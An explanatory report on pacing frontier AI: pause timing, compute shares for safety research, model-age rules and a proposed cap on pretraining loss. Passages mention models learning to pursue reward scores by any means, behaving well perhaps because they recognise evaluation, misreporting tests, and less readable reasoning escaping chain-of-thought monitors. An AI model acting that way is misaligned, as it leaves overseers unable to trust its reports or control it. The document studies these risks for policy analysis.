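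*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that safety work is most productive in a critical window, much like Carlsmith's sweet spot. A six-month pause that ends before the window opens only delays it. If developers then use stored-up chips and methods to move through the window faster, people have less useful time than they would have had without the pause. On this view, a slowdown has to last through the window, and its strength should be adjustable because nobody knows exactly when the window opens.

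Lifland disagrees with Amodei about how much time is needed. He thinks reducing the risk to a very small level will take many years, far more than the United States could spare while China continued. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the pause to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because it might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

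In August the AI Futures Project estimated that China was four to eight months behind the United States and would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of its progress comes from copying theirs. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that a lead in months is the wrong measure. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and as AI takes over research, that compute can be used to run more AI researchers and experiments. The United States could therefore slow down without losing much speed overall, although Parrack examines ways this could go wrong, such as China pooling its chips or export controls failing.

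Gan questions whether delay is necessary at all, using a model that divides the danger into two risks. The first comes from having an AI system of a given strength in use, and it adds up month by month. The second comes from each step up in capability, however slowly a company takes it. Slower research increases the first risk and leaves the second unchanged, but it also gives safety researchers more time to learn before each step, which reduces both.

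Gan started from the AI Futures Project's example, in which going at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and gave safety research more chips, especially early on. The chips came entirely from customers, who lost the equivalent of about two months of service, and capabilities arrived no later. The chance of catastrophe fell to 51%, within one percentage point of the result for the best rule tested that also slowed capabilities research. These figures depend on assumed risks that nobody can measure, but they suggest that a company might get much of the benefit of a slowdown by moving chips from customers to safety research.

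That result is weaker if capabilities research takes more than about 64% of a company's compute. Taking chips from research then becomes the less harmful option for customers, because a cut from such a large share causes little delay. Gan cites one frontier company's accounts for 2026, in which at least 73% of compute spending was for uses other than serving paying customers. The result is also weaker if people learn to make AI safe mostly by running experiments and AI researchers, because more chips can then substitute for time. If much of the learning happens at human speed, as people study failures, argue about them and build institutions, more chips help relatively little and delay is worth more.

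### The laboratory under a share, a cap and an age rule

The imaginary laboratory already divides its chips according to the August shares, and gets 30,000 agent-workdays of safety research a day. If it had started with the allocation in Larsen and Dean's example, it would have had only 4,000 chips for research outside capabilities. With the same two-fifths of them running copies, it would get 4,800 workdays a day. A minimum share for safety research can therefore increase research labor severalfold, and protect that labor when customers would pay more for the chips.

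A 15% cap on capabilities research offers no such protection by itself. If the laboratory follows Larsen and Dean's second allocation, with 11% for other research, it gets 13,200 workdays a day. But the laboratory could also obey the cap by selling all the freed chips to customers, leaving none of them for safety research.

Because alignment research is a kind of AI research, the nine-month rule would cover it unless the rule made an exemption. The number of workdays would stay the same, but all 10,000 copies would have to be of a nine-month-old model. At the seven-month doubling time, a laboratory whose newest model can do eight-hour tasks would have to use one limited to tasks of a little over three hours for alignment research, or about 80 minutes if progress were twice as fast. Annawang's version allows only safety testing during its shorter wait, so it has a similar effect for less time.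 Anthropic's 14-day wait covers only research aimed at capabilities, so its alignment researchers can use a new model immediately.

The AI Futures Project would like to exempt safety research, testing and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if they proved too complicated or too easy to abuse. It suggests that one way to keep them is to combine the age rule with a minimum share for published safety research and ban safety research on all other chips. The laboratory could then use its newest model only on those 25,000 chips, where everyone can see the results.

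None of these rules stops capability from rising. If the laboratory's total number of chips doubles every six months, its 5,000 capabilities chips become 20,000 after a year and are still 5% of the total. The laboratory will eventually finish a model that can do month-long tasks. Under the age rule, it must then wait nine months before using that model to help develop the next one.

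## A limit on pretraining loss, November and December 2026

Limits on research compute slow the discovery of better training methods, but they do not cap model capability. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a cap based on pretraining loss, which is how badly a newly pretrained model predicts text it has not seen. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. It falls when pretraining improves, whether through more chips, cleaner data or a better algorithm.

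### How to score a prediction

At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. To score the model, a tester looks up the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Over a test text of N tokens, the score is

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × [ln p(1) + ln p(2) + ... + ln p(N)]

where p(i) is the probability that the model gave to token i after reading everything before it. If three tokens got probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, their negative logarithms are 0.11, 0.69 and 1.61, and the log-perplexity is 0.80. A model that was always certain and always right would score zero. Researchers call the exponential of this score the perplexity. A log-perplexity of 0.70 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, so the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

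A weak model can lower its loss by learning spelling and common phrases. Once it has learned those, most of the tokens it still gets wrong are hard ones, such as those in the total at the bottom of an invoice or the line of code that fixes a bug. To predict them better, the model has to learn some arithmetic or infer what the program is for, so better prediction tends to bring broader ability. Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor, because a model that predicts a text well can also store it in fewer bits. In his view, most other techniques in modern AI use the intelligence that pretraining produces.

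It is much harder to predict which abilities will appear at which loss. The essay *scaling hypothesis* points out that nobody had predicted that OpenAI's GPT-3 would be able to pick up a new task from examples in its input, an ability called meta-learning.

### OpenAI's curve and the proposed limit

Pachocki made his proposal in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), published on November 22. He also released the log-perplexity of OpenAI's pretrained models since GPT-3.5, measured on held-out text from the company's codebase. Companies normally keep such figures secret. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Scores then stayed nearly flat for almost three years. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to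 late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

Pretraining started to improve again with GPT-5.3. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to log-perplexity, which fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for a model that OpenAI had not released by November.

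Pachocki wrote that a model with a loss of about 0.76 had started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be and thinks today's tests may miss them. At the 2026 pace, OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in two and a half months and to 0.68 in four. At the earlier pace, reaching 0.70 would have taken nearly a year and a half.

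He therefore proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would commit not to cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning and flag signs of misbehavior. After reaching the first milestone, developers would move on to a second limit with its own milestone. As loss falls, he expects today's main methods of auditing alignment to work less well and models to become more aware of evaluation and training.

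Unlike the six-month pause letter of 2023, this proposal states a reason to end the hold. But Pachocki did not say what the limit would be or who would enforce it. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) reports that three people quickly defended the idea by saying it wasn't a specific proposal. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to that post, doubted that anyone would soon find strong evidence that it was safe to resume. If he is right, developers would have to keep the limit much longer than they expected or accept weak evidence.

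Pachocki himself named four difficulties. Laboratories' figures are hard to compare, a loss value does not correspond to any practical test, the measure ignores progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low loss can go. The last difficulty arises because some text is unpredictable, such as a random password in a file of code. No one can tell how much room for improvement is left without knowing how much of the remaining loss comes from such text.

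### Tokens of different sizes

Anthropic's first Claude model, from March 2023, had a loss of 0.313 on the company's own scale. A regulator that applied a limit of 0.70 directly to the published figures would ban that model and allow GPT-6.2 Astra. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that each laboratory uses its own data and units, so people can compare only the shapes of the curves.

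Laboratories also split text into tokens differently. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, GPT-3 used a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and GPT-4 one of about 100,000. A long word may be one token in a large vocabulary and three in a smaller one. The last of the three is usually easy to guess from the first two, so smaller tokens lower the average loss per token without improving the model's predictions. Davidmanheim writes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI.

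Suppose two models read the same text of 5,000 characters.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the text | 1,300 | 1,900 |
| Log-perplexity per token | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Total for the text | 910 | 950 |
| Per character | 0.182 | 0.190 |

Model B has the lower score per token but predicts the text worse. A limit of 0.60 per token would ban Model B and allow the better Model A. The totals are comparable because the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, however the text is split. Dividing the total by the number of characters gives a score that doesn't depend on the vocabulary.

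Everyone would still have to use the same text, and it would have to be newer than the models' training data. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a reasonable third party could make such a dataset fairly easily (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, AI Futures Project, 2026).

The choice of text may matter less than expected. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* scored 19 models on mixtures of web text, code and miscellaneous data, all newer than the models' knowledge cutoffs. Scores on the three mixtures correlated strongly, but scores on individual datasets did not always. A regulator should therefore use a broad mixture.

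A change of vocabulary can also distort a single company's curve. OpenAI adopted a new vocabulary with GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the published scores may not correct for it. If the new vocabulary needed 5% fewer tokens for the same code (an assumed figure), GPT-4o's 0.904 would equal 0.859 in GPT-4's units, and part of the flat stretch would be an artifact of the change.

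The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that measurement may explain the curve's shape, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out text. Anthropic's curve also gets steeper, but by less. Its loss fell by about 0.018 a year from the first Claude to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and by about 0.031 a year from then to an unreleased model of November 2026. The acceleration is probably real, but a factor of seven may not hold for the whole industry.

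### What a compute cap misses

On December 4 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and published Anthropic's loss curve. At almost the same time his colleague Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including models that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, in many cases far less. A 10^26 FLOP cap on training runs would therefore have allowed most of the year's Claude models.

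According to 机器之心, Kaplan's explanation is that better algorithms now account for most of the growth in capability. He thinks a developer could do research as fast as it liked and stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in one run. Under a loss limit, a developer could not use those algorithms to pretrain a better predictor. For much the same reason, a METR staff member, speaking personally, called perplexity a much better basis for pacing than compute alone.

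MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* notes that outsiders can verify training compute by monitoring chips. Inspectors would lose this advantage under a loss limit, because verifying loss requires access to the model. The test takes little compute, however. Running 10 million tokens through the imaginary laboratory's 500-billion-parameter model takes 10^19 FLOP, or about seven hours on one of the laboratory's chips.

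A loss limit is also easier to comply with than a benchmark ceiling. Loss usually falls gradually during pretraining, so a developer can watch it and stop before reaching the limit. A test of coding or agentic skills would give a misleadingly low result at that stage, because the model has not yet learned to write code on request or act as an agent.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

The main weakness of a loss limit is that it doesn't cover anything that happens after pretraining. Kaplan showed this by comparing OpenAI's published losses with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The last column gives public scores from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which are within about three points of Anthropic's.

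| Model | Log-perplexity | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128 to 130 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 |

OpenAI reportedly built o1 and o3 on the pretrained model behind GPT-4o, which would explain their nearly identical losses. Most of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, a much stronger model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, while their index values rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

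Loss also does not measure the benefit of thinking time. Pachocki notes that chain-of-thought reasoning helps greatly with hard problems but does not lower a model's perplexity.

Even when both measures improve, the rise in the index for a given fall in loss varies. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, Anthropic's loss fell by 0.002 and the index rose by 4.7 points. From Fable 5.2 to the unreleased November model, loss fell by 0.012 and the index rose by 6.9 points. The index rose about four times as much per thousandth of loss in the first case, though rounding makes that ratio uncertain. 机器之心 reports that METR similarly found that the rise in OpenAI's index did not accelerate nearly as much as the fall in its loss.

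Ivanov tried to measure how quickly capability rises when loss stays fixed. He fitted a linear model to 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026:

capability index = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date

He adjusted the log-perplexities for differences in vocabulary. The coefficient c, the yearly gain at constant loss, was 6.9 index points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The open-weight frontier as a whole gained 13.3 points a year over the reasoning era, so capability at fixed loss rose 52% as fast as the frontier (interval 35% to 75%).

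If the result carries over to the leading companies, a loss limit would at most roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does. Open-weight developers may have learned from the outputs of stronger closed models, which would also be subject to the limit. On the other hand, a company that could no longer improve its pretraining would put more effort into everything else, so capability might rise faster than in his data.

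### More reinforcement learning

Kaplan expects companies to respond to a limit on pretraining by applying very heavy reinforcement learning to smaller and cheaper pretrained models. They might even move ordinary next-token prediction into the later stage of training. An inspector would then have to decide when pretraining had ended.

He argues that this could make AI less safe, because strong pretrained models seem to generalize better from alignment training. Anthropic post-trained four models of increasing strength in the same period and ran automated audits for misaligned behavior. The stronger models had lower scores, which are better: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But reinforcement learning can strengthen bad habits. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, and a mistake in how one gives rewards can teach a model to pursue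 scores by any means. Kaplan links some recently reported alignment incidents to faulty environments.

Four models from one company are thin evidence, which Kaplan calls preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being evaluated, so it may have behaved well partly because it recognized the test.

The case for limiting pretraining is that it may be harder to see what better pretrained models are doing. OpenAI found that as loss falls, its models can complete a wider range of tasks without writing out their reasoning. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat less readable. Monitors that read this reasoning would therefore catch less. Kaplan accepts these findings but replies that pretraining also improves the models used as monitors. He considers it more dangerous to limit pretraining and leave reinforcement learning unrestricted. Neither he nor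 Pachocki has an experiment that directly compares the two dangers.

### Making a model look worse

A company subject to a loss limit would want its loss to look high. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. If the model gives Z a probability of zero, its log-perplexity becomes infinite as soon as a Z appears in the test text, so it would pass any loss limit, however capable it was.

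A milder trick would be for the developer to make the model put 5% of its probability, at every step, on a token that never occurs, and then block that token whenever anyone uses the model. The other tokens keep their relative probabilities, so the model's answers don't change. But its log-perplexity rises by −ln(0.95), or about 0.05, which would take a model from 0.68 to 0.73.

An auditor would spot that quickly, but other changes have innocent explanations. Developers usually make smaller and smaller corrections to the weights toward the end of pretraining, which lowers loss. A company could shorten this phase and let reinforcement learning make up the difference. It could also train the model on a task other than predicting the next token, such as filling in missing words, or format its training data differently from the test text. Larsen and colleagues concede that it may be unclear which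 of these changes count as gaming.

Kaplan adds that a company gives up almost nothing by raising its pretraining loss, because neither customers nor staff use the raw pretrained model. To lower its score on a broad capability index, the company would have to sell a worse product or deceive its auditors.

Stein-Perlman also thinks perplexity is easy to manipulate. Davidmanheim partly disagrees because he thinks most other plausible measures are easier to game, though he grants that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be very easy. Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training code and data, then briefly train the model to bring out any predictive ability the company had hidden. They expect auditors to notice blatant gaming and improve the standard over time.

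### Stored algorithms, and a repair

Larsen and colleagues analyze a simple version of the proposal, under which companies would not train models with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They consider it good, but worse than other ways of slowing AI. Like a delay to training runs, it would create an overhang of unused algorithms. If OpenAI's researchers kept finding improvements at the 2026 pace, a year under a loss limit of 0.73 would leave them with enough improvements to reach about 0.57 in the first run afterward. That jump would skip the whole window in which Pachocki expects new capabilities. The real jump would probably be smaller, because nobody could test the new methods in a full-size run.

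This overhang would be somewhat smaller than the one under a cap on general capability, because companies could keep using their advances in post-training. Larsen and colleagues also argue that an overhang does net harm only if the faster progress afterward outweighs the time gained.

They propose limiting progress in pretraining algorithms as well as frontier training runs. That would slow the growth of the stock, but it would raise the same difficulty as limits on research compute, because someone would have to decide which experiments count as pretraining research. A single experiment might show both how to lower loss and how to train a permitted model more cheaply.

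Even without the repair, they would support the limit if a reasonable third party administered it. The limit would slow progress somewhat and give companies a shared standard, to which they could later add limits on post-training. Stein-Perlman is more negative and considers limits on the models themselves a fundamentally bad way to pace AI. He prefers caps on research compute, with deployment lags as his second choice.

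Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with other measures:

- a capability index for finished models
- tests of whether a model can evade monitoring
- estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research and how far humans remain involved

He also supports Amodei's proposals for independent evaluators inside companies and waiting periods for new models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) likewise gives at least as much weight to the share of development work done by AI, and to progress in monitoring it, as to the usual measures of performance.

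### The laboratory reaches its limit

Suppose the imaginary laboratory's model has a log-perplexity of 0.75 on a shared test text, measured in the same units for every company, and the law forbids anything lower. The laboratory can still run copies on all its chips, so its safety researchers keep their 30,000 agent-workdays a day. If a model misreports its tests, the laboratory can repair it as often as necessary, because the limit doesn't cover post-training.

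Now the laboratory's engineers find a pretraining method that reaches a loss of 0.75 with half as many parameters. Under a compute cap, the laboratory could use the method to train a stronger model, but the loss limit only allows a smaller model with the same loss. If each copy then needs half a chip, safety research doubles to 60,000 agent-workdays a day. The laboratory can also save the method and use it to train a large model when the limit ends.

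Capability creep comes from the other layers. At Ivanov's rate, the laboratory's models would gain about 21 index points in three years, roughly the gap between GPT-4o and o3, with no change in loss. The laboratory could speed this up by moving the 5,000 chips it uses for capabilities research to reinforcement learning and better scaffolds. Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could most likely build even smarter systems despite the limit. In that case, the laboratory's models could go from day-long tasks to tasks of a month or longer while their log-perplexity stayed at 0.75.
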